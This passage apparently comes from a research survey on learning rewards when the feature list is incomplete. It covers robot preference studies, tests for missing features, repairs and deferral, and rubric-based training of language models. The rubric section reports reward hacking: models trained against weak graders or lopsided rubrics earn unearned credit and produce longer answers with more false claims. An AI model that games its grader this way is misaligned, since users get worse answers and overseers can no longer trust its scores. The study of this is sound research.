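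The researchers tried this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, confidence was low for every set of weights.

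Two variations went less well. When people stood or sat in a different place, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. The missing feature was correlated with a listed one, as in omitted-attribute bias. In the other variation, people tried to keep the cup near the table, which was a listed feature. The robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the listed features seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly. No feature was missing, and all 12 demonstrations together led the robot to the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

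In a separate study, 12 people corrected the moving arm by hand. When a correction concerned an unlisted feature, the confidence test significantly reduced the damage to the robot's behaviour, compared with a learner that learned from every push. When the correction concerned a listed feature, the two performed about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the confidence test, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Ignoring a push that the listed features can't explain keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference, but it doesn't teach the robot the right one. Designers who want to find missing features should record the ignored pushes and ask people about them.

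Bobu and colleagues expect the principle to extend to comparisons, where low confidence would mean that a person's answers look almost random under any weights. This would detect the resident who rejects every lawn crossing, if the lawns are unrelated to the listed features. But matched pairs can't change β, even if the answers are unanimous, because the model predicts 50% at every level of confidence when the listed features are equal.

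### Comparing the reward with a flexible model

Another way to look for a missing feature is to check whether a model with access to more information predicts people's choices better. The following figures are invented. The designers hold back some comparisons from training and see how often each model predicts the answer:

| Predictor (invented example) | Correct on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the listed features | 70% |
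| Flexible model using the same features | 72% |
| Flexible model using full recordings of the routes | 80% |
| Best possible, given how often residents agree with themselves | 82–90% |

The gain from 70% to 72% comes from a better formula, such as one in which the tenth close pass counts for more than the first. The gain from 72% to 80% comes from information that the listed features don't contain, which is the sign of a missing feature. Without the second row, the designers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a better formula or from new information. The driving experiment in the first section, where a learned feature improved predictions for 14 of 15 drivers, had the same problem.

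The last row needs some care, because the rate at which residents agree with themselves can differ from the best accuracy a model could reach. If residents answer each comparison twice and give the same answer 82% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%. It is 90% if they choose their usual answer with the same probability p in every comparison, because two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 82% when p is 90%. It is 82% if they are certain in 64% of the comparisons and toss a coin in the rest, because 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82 is then both the rate at which they agree with themselves and the largest share of their answers a model could predict.

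A model that uses recordings may predict no better than one limited to the listed features, but this is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Flexible models need a lot of data, and a few hundred answers may be too few for one to learn to recognize lawns in a video. The model also can't learn about anything missing from the recordings. When it does predict better, it may be using something that is only correlated with what people care about, such as a stretch of green that usually indicates a park. A gap between the models is therefore a reason to look for a missing feature and to build matched pairs that test the likely candidates.

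### Unstable answers and misunderstood options

A reward can fit people's answers badly even when no feature is missing from the list. The surveys by Boerstler and colleagues show how much of a poor fit may come from people answering the same comparison differently when it is repeated. Participants saw patients only as tables of four or five features, all available to the models, so no hidden fact about a patient could have driven the choices. Even so, in the second study people departed from their usual answer about 12–14% of the time in the three controversial comparisons, while they were consistent about 99% of the time in the three easy ones. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed were perfectly consistent in all six repeated comparisons.

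People changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one comparison), which suggests difficulty more than carelessness. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts more inconsistency in close comparisons, so this pattern alone doesn't indicate a missing feature. If the feature list is complete, a matched pair should be the closest comparison, so a steady preference for one of the two patients is hard to explain by instability.

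Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session of about 60 answers and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. In the second study, flexible models agreed 79.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the exercise with answers generated by a fixed rule, the models agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the original disagreement could therefore have come from fitting models to so few answers, rather than from people changing their minds. Designers who compare a feature-based reward with a flexible model should run a similar check, using artificial answers that depend only on the listed features, to see how large a gap their method produces when no feature is missing.

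The learner may also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Its conclusion would be wrong even if its list included all the relevant features.

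Their experiments used simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds with patches of lava. The effect depended on how the person's real options differed from the ones the robot assumed. When both sets included the person's best option and one set contained the other, the mismatch helped as much as it hurt, so on average it made no difference. The worst results came when the best option was unavailable to the person and each set contained options that the other lacked. The person might then choose the better of two bad paths, which happened to be the worst path on the robot's list. The robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. The average loss in this group was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also included everything the person could have chosen. A robot that assumes too many options is therefore usually safer than one that omits some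 of the real ones.

Comparison questions avoid much of this problem because the person can see both options, but a resident may still miss the cyclist in one film or assume that a parcel left at the wrong door counts as delivered. The designers can let people replay the films, as Merker and colleagues did, and ask some of them to describe both outcomes before choosing. If the preference disappears once people understand the options, it wasn't evidence of a missing feature.

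### Targeted questions about listed features

A method can produce good questions and still be unable to find a missing feature. Merker and colleagues' method for choosing comparison questions starts from a person's imperfect demonstrations and divides the listed features into those the person taught well, those still underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task. A language model decides which are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the underspecified ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons by expected information, so it asks mostly about the underspecified features. It can also tell the person which of these to focus on.

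In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true value of the paths it ranked highest. Their starting beliefs improved the score over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the robot was unsure about both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

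When only one feature was underspecified, the simulated results with explanations of where to look improved at first and then declined, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the rest. Some of the 12 people in the user study had the same difficulty, including one who wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The learned reward was best when the robot used both the explanations and the revised starting beliefs. Participants found the explained questions easier to answer, but they didn't rank those versions significantly higher overall.

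This is good evidence that a robot can determine neglected weights with few questions. It doesn't show whether a robot can find missing features, because the experimenters told participants the four objectives, all of which were on the robot's list. They also gave the robot the correct division of features, so the user study didn't test whether it could work out what it was unsure of.

The method could even make a missing feature harder to find. When the robot asks people to focus on the laptop, it assumes they ignore everything else. Under that assumption, it can learn nothing from a comparison of two paths that don't differ with respect to the laptop. Someone who follows the instruction may also stop noticing that the arm keeps swinging past a child's face. Designers who use targeted questions should therefore include some matched pairs without telling people what to watch. If those pairs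 reveal a concern, the next step is to teach the robot a new feature.

The table below covers the main tests and checks.

| Test or check | What it can detect | What it can't detect or distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, "neither" and "I need to know more" | Concerns that people notice and can describe | Concerns they overlook or prefer not to mention |
| Matched pairs, one answer per person | A missing feature on which most people lean the same way | Opposed preferences that cancel out |
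| Matched pairs, repeated for each person | A stable individual preference, even when others disagree | Anything that never varies in the pairs or doesn't show in the films |
| Confidence test on corrections and demonstrations | Behaviour that no setting of the weights explains | A missing feature that is correlated with a listed one; whether the fault lies in the list or in the model of the person |
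| Flexible model using full recordings | Useful information that the listed features leave out | Anything the recordings omit, or that the model has too little data to learn |
| Repeating ordinary comparisons | How unstable people's answers are | Whether a steady answer depends on a listed or an unlisted concern |
| Asking people to describe the options | Options that people overlooked or misunderstood | Missing features, unless people happen to mention them |
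| Targeted questions about underspecified features | The weights of neglected features on the list | Any missing feature |

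## Repairing an incomplete feature set

When a matched-pair test shows that residents care about something the delivery robot doesn't measure, the right repair depends on how well people can describe it. One resident may be able to name the concern, such as ruts in a lawn. Another may only be able to show where the robot bothers her, and a third may keep preferring one film to another without knowing why. Vaguer descriptions usually mean that the repair needs more data and the resulting reward is harder to interpret, so designers should try the simplest repair that fits the description they have.

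### Adding a concern that people can name

If residents say they object to lawn crossings, the designers can add the number of crossings to the feature list. But the old comparisons may not be enough to estimate its weight. Perhaps nobody kept recordings from which to count the crossings, or the compared routes never differed in how many they had, or the number of crossings always varied together with something else.

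Suppose that in every old comparison the two routes had equal close passes, and each extra lawn crossing saved exactly three minutes. Without lawns on its list, the learner settled on a weight of +0.1 per minute, as if residents liked slow deliveries. If w_d is the weight on a minute and w_l the weight on a lawn crossing, the old answers determine only one combination of the two:

w_d − w_l / 3 = 0.1

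Weights of −0.2 and −0.9 fit this equation, as do weights of −0.1 and −0.6, and weights of +0.1 and 0. More answers about the same kind of pair can't distinguish among these solutions.

The designers need new pairs of routes that differ only in lawn crossings. If two routes take equally long and only one crosses a lawn, the three candidates predict that 71%, 65% and 50% of answers will favour the lawn-free route. About 50 answers are enough to tell 71% from 50% with a margin of three standard deviations, but telling 71% from 65% takes more than 400. Pairs that differ by three crossings make the first two candidates easier to tell apart, because their predictions are then 94% and 86%.

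If the new answers put w_l at −0.9, the equation gives w_d = −0.2, so the old answers become useful again. The designers should therefore refit all the weights together on all the data. If they froze the old weights and fitted only the new one, the robot would avoid lawns but still dawdle.

Real routes that differ only in lawns may be hard to find, so the designers can instead edit a film to replace the grass with paving while keeping the robot's path the same. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea for correcting robots. A push on a robot arm changes many features at once, but if a person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, only that object can explain the change.

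### Having a language model write the feature

Sometimes people can see that the robot did something wrong but can't define a feature that measures it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to define the missing feature. The robot plans the best path under its current reward. The language model receives that path, a person's demonstration and a description of the scene, and proposes one feature that would explain the difference between the path and the demonstration. It then writes code to compute the feature, and the robot relearns its reward weights. The cycle repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

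They scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When a simulated arm had to avoid a laptop that had moved since training, their method scored 0.93, while a reward learned directly from the 97 numbers describing the arm and the objects scored 0.38. For keeping away from a person who had moved, the scores were much closer, at 0.53 and 0.44. The experiments used the true features to decide when to stop adding new ones. A real robot doesn't have the true features, so a person would have to judge whether its behaviour was right.

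*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a successor, FLEX, which starts from a spoken or typed correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. FLEX then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated navigation problems, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The earlier method, which can only add features, fell to 0.59 when a feature had to be widened. Asking the language model for a new feature list in a single step produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

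Both methods depend on the language model's predictions of what people usually want. Peng and colleagues say that theirs works only when these predictions match the desired behaviour, and FLEX has trouble with personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are also the ones designers are most likely to have missed. Both methods used GPT-4o. Current models would probably make better predictions, but none can infer that a resident's dog is buried under her lawn unless she mentions it.

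Language can also help without adding any features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks which parts of the robot's state matter. In simulation, this worked as well as or better than simply feeding the instruction to the reward network, which could easily learn accidental correlations.

Before the designers put a generated feature forward for approval, they should run its code on cases with known answers.

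### Teaching a feature by showing it

A resident may know where the robot disturbs her but be unable to say how distance, direction and walls combine to make it disturbing. She could steer the robot from the most disturbing spot, under her bedroom window, to a place where she no longer minds it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) call such a movement a feature trace in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. In their main example, a person moves a robot arm from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away, and repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

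The method assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace. By default, it also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, although the person can enter percentages if this isn't so. A small neural network φ then learns to give each state s a feature value. The chance that s has more of the feature than another state s′ has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

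P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

order loss = −Σ log P(earlier state > later state)

matching loss = −Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The order loss covers every pair of states within a trace. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the earlier state's value is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. The matching loss compares the starts of different traces with each other, and does the same for the ends. Each pair adds the least when its two values are equal (1.39, compared with 1.63 when they differ by 1). A constant λ sets the weight of the matching loss.

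A trace contains many comparisons. In one experiment, the traces averaged 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs per trace. Ten traces therefore yield about 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 matched pairs. These pairs aren't independent judgements, because they all come from ten movements of one person's hand.

When a correction fits the robot's existing features poorly, the robot asks for traces, learns the new feature and adds it with a weight of zero. It then uses the original correction to set the weight. In the experiments, the robot adjusted only the new feature's weight at this point, which is risky if the missing feature has already distorted the other weights.

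With an expert teacher, four traces were enough to teach a real robot arm simple features such as height above the table. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and even then the arm learned only its general shape. Bobu and colleagues then removed one of three features from the robot's feature set and retaught it with traces. The resulting reward was closer to the true one than the reward learned by a neural network from demonstrations, at every amount of data they tried. That neural network had the two remaining features as inputs, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

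Twelve people new to the method each gave ten traces for each of three features in an online simulator. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. A single feature taught this way still produced a better reward than the network did, but the advantage was no longer reliable when novices taught all the features in the reward. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify and teach a concern of their own. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for anyone to know what to trace.

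### Learning from choices that nobody can explain

If residents consistently prefer one film but can neither say why nor demonstrate the difference, the designers can train a neural network to find a pattern in their choices. In their driving study, Katz and colleagues added one learned feature to four handwritten ones. They trained the network on 70 of each driver's comparisons and used the other 30 to pick the best 5 of 40 training attempts.

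The learned feature made the rewards more personal. With the handwritten features alone, the best trajectory was almost the same for nearly every driver. The trajectories varied once the learned feature was added, and all were safe except the one for the only driver for whom the feature had not improved predictions.

The learned feature was also hard to interpret. The network has about 600 parameters, and Katz and colleagues had to draw charts that varied one or two inputs at a time to see what it did. For one driver, the feature combined heading, staying on the road and keeping clear of the other car. The charts also showed that it did not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because the network's inputs gave only the distance between them. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, this driver turned out to prefer being in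 front.

Mehta and Losey went further and learned the whole reward from the positions of the robot and the objects around it. Their learner generates slightly distorted versions of each demonstration or correction and trains a network to score the human's version higher. It also learns from people's rankings of the robot's own movements. In their user study, 15 people guided a robot arm, five on each of three tasks, and each gave the learner six inputs. The learner outperformed all three comparison methods at keeping away from the person and two of them on the other tasks. Teaching and learning took about ten minutes.

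### Do learned rewards make feature lists unnecessary?

Mehta and Losey's results are a good argument for dropping predefined features. They simulated 500 people with different preferences over three features and removed one feature from a standard learner's list. The more comparisons this learner received, the worse it did, because it interpreted every answer using only the two remaining features. A network with no predefined features avoided this error and ended up closer to what the people wanted. In another simulation, with six inputs per person, the network did about as well as a method that knew all the relevant features. Designers can't foresee every relevant feature, so a method that loses little when the list is right and gains a lot when it is wrong looks like the safer choice.

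The loss isn't always small. When the standard learner had all three features, it clearly beat the network. In separate tests with demonstrations and corrections, when the robot already had the right features, the network was also worse at carrying a cup upright. Studies also disagree on whether networks do better than feature traces. Mehta and Losey found that their network did better when a feature was missing, even though the trace method received ten extra traces per missing feature. Bobu and colleagues had found that traces did better than a different network, which learned from demonstrations alone. Both comparisons used simple scenes with few objects, and in each, the team's own method did better.

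A network without named features still depends on which inputs its designers choose, as with the feeding robot when its reward had no information about the food. Designers also choose which outcomes people see. Katz and colleagues generated all their driving questions from the four handwritten features. The questions showed trajectories that were optimal for different weights on those features, so drivers could react to other aspects of driving only where the trajectories happened to differ in them. Designers also write the instructions, which in Mehta and Losey's user study told each participant which task to teach. Finally, designers choose whom to ask, and the participants in these studies were mostly people on or near a university campus.

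With learned rewards, designers don't have to name every feature in advance, but their choices are harder to contest. A town council can notice that "lawns" is missing from a list of nine concerns, but it's unlikely to notice that a robot's map doesn't distinguish grass from gravel.

For the delivery robot, it is more sensible to keep the named features, add one learned feature, and record how often the addition changes which route the robot takes. Someone can look through the cases if it changes 2% of the choices, but at 40% the named features no longer describe what the robot is doing, and the designers should find out what the network has picked up. Limits on speed and distance should stay outside the learned reward, since Mehta and Losey can't guarantee safe behaviour without them.

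### Replacing the list with a conversation

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) replaces the feature list with a conversation. A person comments on several examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others, and the person explains why these do or don't matter. After the person responds to another case that the model is uncertain about, the model uses the whole conversation to classify new behaviour as acceptable or not.

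In the first study, 21 people taught the system what "respectful" behaviour meant for an agent gathering apples among its neighbours. In the second, nine people taught it how a driverless car should act in Moral Machine dilemmas. The comparison method used people's explained examples but left out the reflective conversation.

| | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 9 |
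| Accuracy with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 labels from each person | 59% | 79% |
| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |

(The figures for respectful behaviour count acceptable and unacceptable cases equally, so guessing would score 50%.)

Reflection improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second study had nine people and its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. People labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the gain may come from their definitions moving closer to the model's, rather than the model's moving closer to theirs.

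The conversation was most useful where people disagreed about what mattered. Participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the orchard, while three others used seven features each, so a shared list would have fit the group poorly.

In the driving dilemmas, the network learned from 26 coded features of each scenario and scored 14 points higher than the conversation method. It needed 30 labels, whereas the conversation used six examples. But participants labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 would take about seven, less than half the length of the conversation. The language model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would probably use the conversation better, so the 14-point gap is weak evidence about today's systems.

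Even without a feature list, the designer's assumptions still enter the conversation. The designers chose the word "respectful" and wrote the text version of the orchard that the language model received. The program also used features to sort the agent's behaviour into groups and picked one example from each, so features still influenced what people saw. The language model's suggestions also influenced participants, several of whom revised their definitions after it proposed alternatives.

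If the person never mentions a concern, it has whatever influence the model's training happens to give it, whereas a feature list would give it a weight of zero. If a resident doesn't think of wheelchair users, the model may still take them into account, which is an advantage over the list. But nobody has written down how much they count, and the same conversation may produce a different reward when the developers replace the model with a newer version. People can read the transcript, but they can't tell from it how the model will settle a conflict between two of the concerns it contains.

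As with a master list of objectives, designers should record which concerns came from the model's suggestions and test the finished reward on matched pairs. They could also use the conversation only to find candidate features, then measure them and learn their weights from comparisons.

### Updating and deferring after deployment

Some gaps appear only once the robot is in use, because the town changes or the robot finds routes that nobody filmed. Tests of FLEX used sequences of five corrections, with the objects changing between stages. FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well on earlier and later stages. Competing methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up irrelevant features. Twelve people who tried FLEX in simulation rated it better than two competing methods at understanding their intent, but they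 had been told which preference to express.

It may be fine to delete a feature from a household's reward because of one person's correction, but a town's reward should not stop counting blocked kerbs because someone complained about noise, even if a language model judges kerbs irrelevant to the complaint. The designers should treat corrections as proposed changes and let the people who approved the feature list decide on them. After each change, the designers should also rerun the reward on the earlier comparisons and look at every answer it now gets wrong.

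Until the feature set is repaired, the robot needs to recognise cases that its reward may not cover and leave them to a person. The confidence test that Bobu and colleagues use can detect such cases when someone corrects the robot, but a delivery robot alone in a street at night may have nobody to correct it.

The robot also needs checks that run before it acts. The simplest is to compare a planned trip with the range of trips residents have judged. If they have judged only trips on dry streets in daylight, the robot should ask before it drives through puddles after dark. The check has to cover combinations of features, because residents may have seen fast passes and close passes but never a pass that was both.

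Another check is to train several rewards and have the robot defer when they disagree. Mehta and Losey train three networks and use their disagreements to choose questions for people. This check can't replace the first one, because networks that all lack information about lawns will agree about lawns.

Deferring to an operator also has drawbacks. If the robot makes 200 trips a day and the checks flag 3% of them, the operator gets six questions. At 20% there would be 40, and the operator may start approving them without looking. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. An approved route is a good default, but the robot shouldn't simply stop where it is if that's on a dropped kerb. The operator's answers decide what the robot does that day, but they shouldn't go into the training data as residents' preferences.

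### Choosing a repair

The amounts of data in the table come from small studies and from the lawn example, so they are only starting points.

| What is known about the gap | Repair | What people have to provide | Main drawback or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can name the concern and someone can measure it | Add the feature and refit all the weights | About 50 answers to detect a strong preference, and hundreds to measure it precisely | Old data may not separate the new feature from the others |
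| People can say or demonstrate what went wrong | Have a language model propose the feature and write its code | A correction or a few demonstrations, and someone to check the code | The model may miss unusual preferences |
| People can show where the concern is stronger or weaker | Feature traces | 4 to 10 traces for a simple feature, 20 to 40 for a complex one | The feature has a name but no readable formula |
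| People choose consistently but can't explain why | Learn one extra feature from their choices | About 100 comparisons per person | The feature may mix several concerns |
| The task is new and most features are unknown | Learn the reward from raw observations, within fixed safety limits | 6 to 20 inputs in simple scenes, and probably far more elsewhere | Nobody can read the trade-offs |
| People disagree about what a value means or are still working it out | A reflective conversation, preferably followed by measured features | 15 to 20 minutes per person | The model's suggestions and training influence the result |
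| A case falls outside the tested range | Defer to a person and use an approved default | An operator who has time to look | Too many questions lead to careless approval |

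## Criteria and rubrics for training language models

The delivery robot's designers choose the features, and residents' answers determine the weights. Developers of language models often choose both, by writing a list of criteria and assigning points to each, and then train a model to score well on the list. A model that writes free text can produce almost any answer, so it has even more ways than the robot to score well while doing badly on whatever the list leaves out.

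Developers use criteria in training in three main ways. The oldest is to have people rate every answer on the same fixed qualities. For the dataset HelpSteer2, raters scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. There was no scale for condescension, so a rater who found an answer condescending could only lower its helpfulness score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) converted the overall scores into preferences, counting a gap of one point as slight and a gap of two or more as significant.

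In the second approach, a grader, usually another language model, checks each answer against a rubric, which may be specific to the question. In the third, the developer writes general principles, and a person or a model consults them when judging which answers are better. Principles cover more situations than a rubric does, but they usually leave the trade-offs to whoever applies them.

### How a rubric score works

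Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a page in a public library of AI tests, explains rubric scoring with a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria. (Its labels don't match HealthBench's own categories, so it is probably an illustration and not a real test item.)

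| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = (points for all the criteria the answer meets) / (total of the positive points)

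This is the weighted sum from the first section with yes-or-no features, divided by a constant. The positive points here add up to 22. Four invented answers show what the formula rewards:

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all four topics, but never says what to do if her blood sugar drops | 22 | 1.00 |
| Says what to do if it drops, but leaves out the advice about doses | 18 | 0.82 |
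| Covers all four topics and invents clinical information | 14 | 0.64 |
| Invents nothing, but leaves out needles and doses | 12 | 0.55 |

The first answer gets full marks although it does not help her with one of the two worries she mentioned. An answer can meet the rubric's monitoring criterion by telling her to check her blood sugar before meals.

The third answer beats the fourth for a different reason. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a model can make up for a critical failure by meeting easier criteria. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of them. Both changes make it harder to offset a failure, but neither would help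 the woman find out what to do when her blood sugar drops.

Even the choice of formula involves a judgement. Some developers also award points for each penalty the answer avoids, and divide by the total of all points regardless of sign. An empty answer to the insulin question then scores 10/32 ≈ 0.31 instead of zero, because it avoids the penalties for making things up and for being too complex.

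### Training on rubrics that language models write

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer that stood in for an expert. These language models also labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

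Gunjal and colleagues wanted the rubrics to cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, and made this one of their principles for generating them. The evidence that the rubrics worked came mainly from how well the trained models did. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had also written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench questions |
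|---|---|
| Grader gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| Grader gives an overall mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and those a language model wrote with a good answer as reference worked about as well as those physicians wrote. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so these tests can't reveal a concern that both the training and test rubrics omit. The researchers also used a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem. On that test, the best rubric method scored 7% higher, in relative terms, than training with overall marks. However, the test checks only whether a model's answers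 are correct, not whether its explanations are readable or relevant.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two problems that such scores can hide, a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves things out. To study the first, they trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one, then had three frontier models check the results. On medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common error was giving full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

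A better grader did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

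The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble. Because of this weighting, training favoured longer answers with more claims, and the number of false claims rose too.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational, since they did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether the damage disappeared. They also ran each training configuration only once. The judges without a rubric were also language models and may be biased toward short answers. That could explain some of the loss in conciseness, but it explains the drop in factual correctness less convincingly.

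Several methods from 2026 try to prevent this kind of failure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins. Revising criteria during training could add a criterion missing from the original rubric, which random omission can't do, but only if something other than the rubric identifies an error that reveals the gap.

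### What HealthBench's validation tests

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has some of the most carefully made rubrics available. According to Inspect Evals, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who have practised across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, meaning how thorough an answer is, and 33% concern accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%).

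A subset called HealthBench Consensus uses 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. According to AI News, a criterion counts for a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed it found it appropriate there. Physicians can reject bad criteria through this kind of vote, but they can't use it to add missing ones.

OpenAI also published 60,896 judgements for checking the grader. In each, a physician said whether an answer met one of the 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these judgements and found that physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

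That is good evidence that the grader can replace a physician in applying a listed criterion, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because the physicians answered only "met" or "not met". The grader could agree with them every time even if the rubric left out the patient's main worry.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians who disagree about such a case may be filling in the missing facts differently, so asking them what else they wanted to know may help designers find gaps.

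*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the criteria of a companion benchmark, HealthBench Professional, against medical guidelines. Of 1,135 criteria, 150 weren't clinical. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 (89%), contradicted 28 and didn't cover 67. For the remaining nine, the guidelines reported a lack of evidence or consensus. Because the check started from the criteria, it couldn't find guideline recommendations that no criterion covers. Finding those would require starting from the guidelines.

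*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for the priorities behind its criteria and weights. It generates its own rubrics from guidelines, which makes it easier to trace why each criterion is included. But a rubric drawn only from treatment guidelines would probably omit many of the 150 non-clinical criteria, such as asking the patient for missing information.

Human doctors' scores also raise a doubt about the rubric. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, compared with 0.49 for answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models released in April 2025. The models may have given better answers, and busy doctors probably also write short replies, which lose points on a rubric that heavily rewards thoroughness. A matched-pair test could help settle this, with physicians who haven't seen the rubric comparing answers that meet exactly the same criteria.

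### Searching people's choices for unnamed features

Developers also have millions of comparisons between answers, usually with no record of why people preferred one answer to the other. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search such data for features that nobody named in advance.

The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using only a few of its available features, learns 32 features from these subtractions. Each feature is a recurring difference between answers, and about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads pairs where a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of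 winning, after allowing for length.

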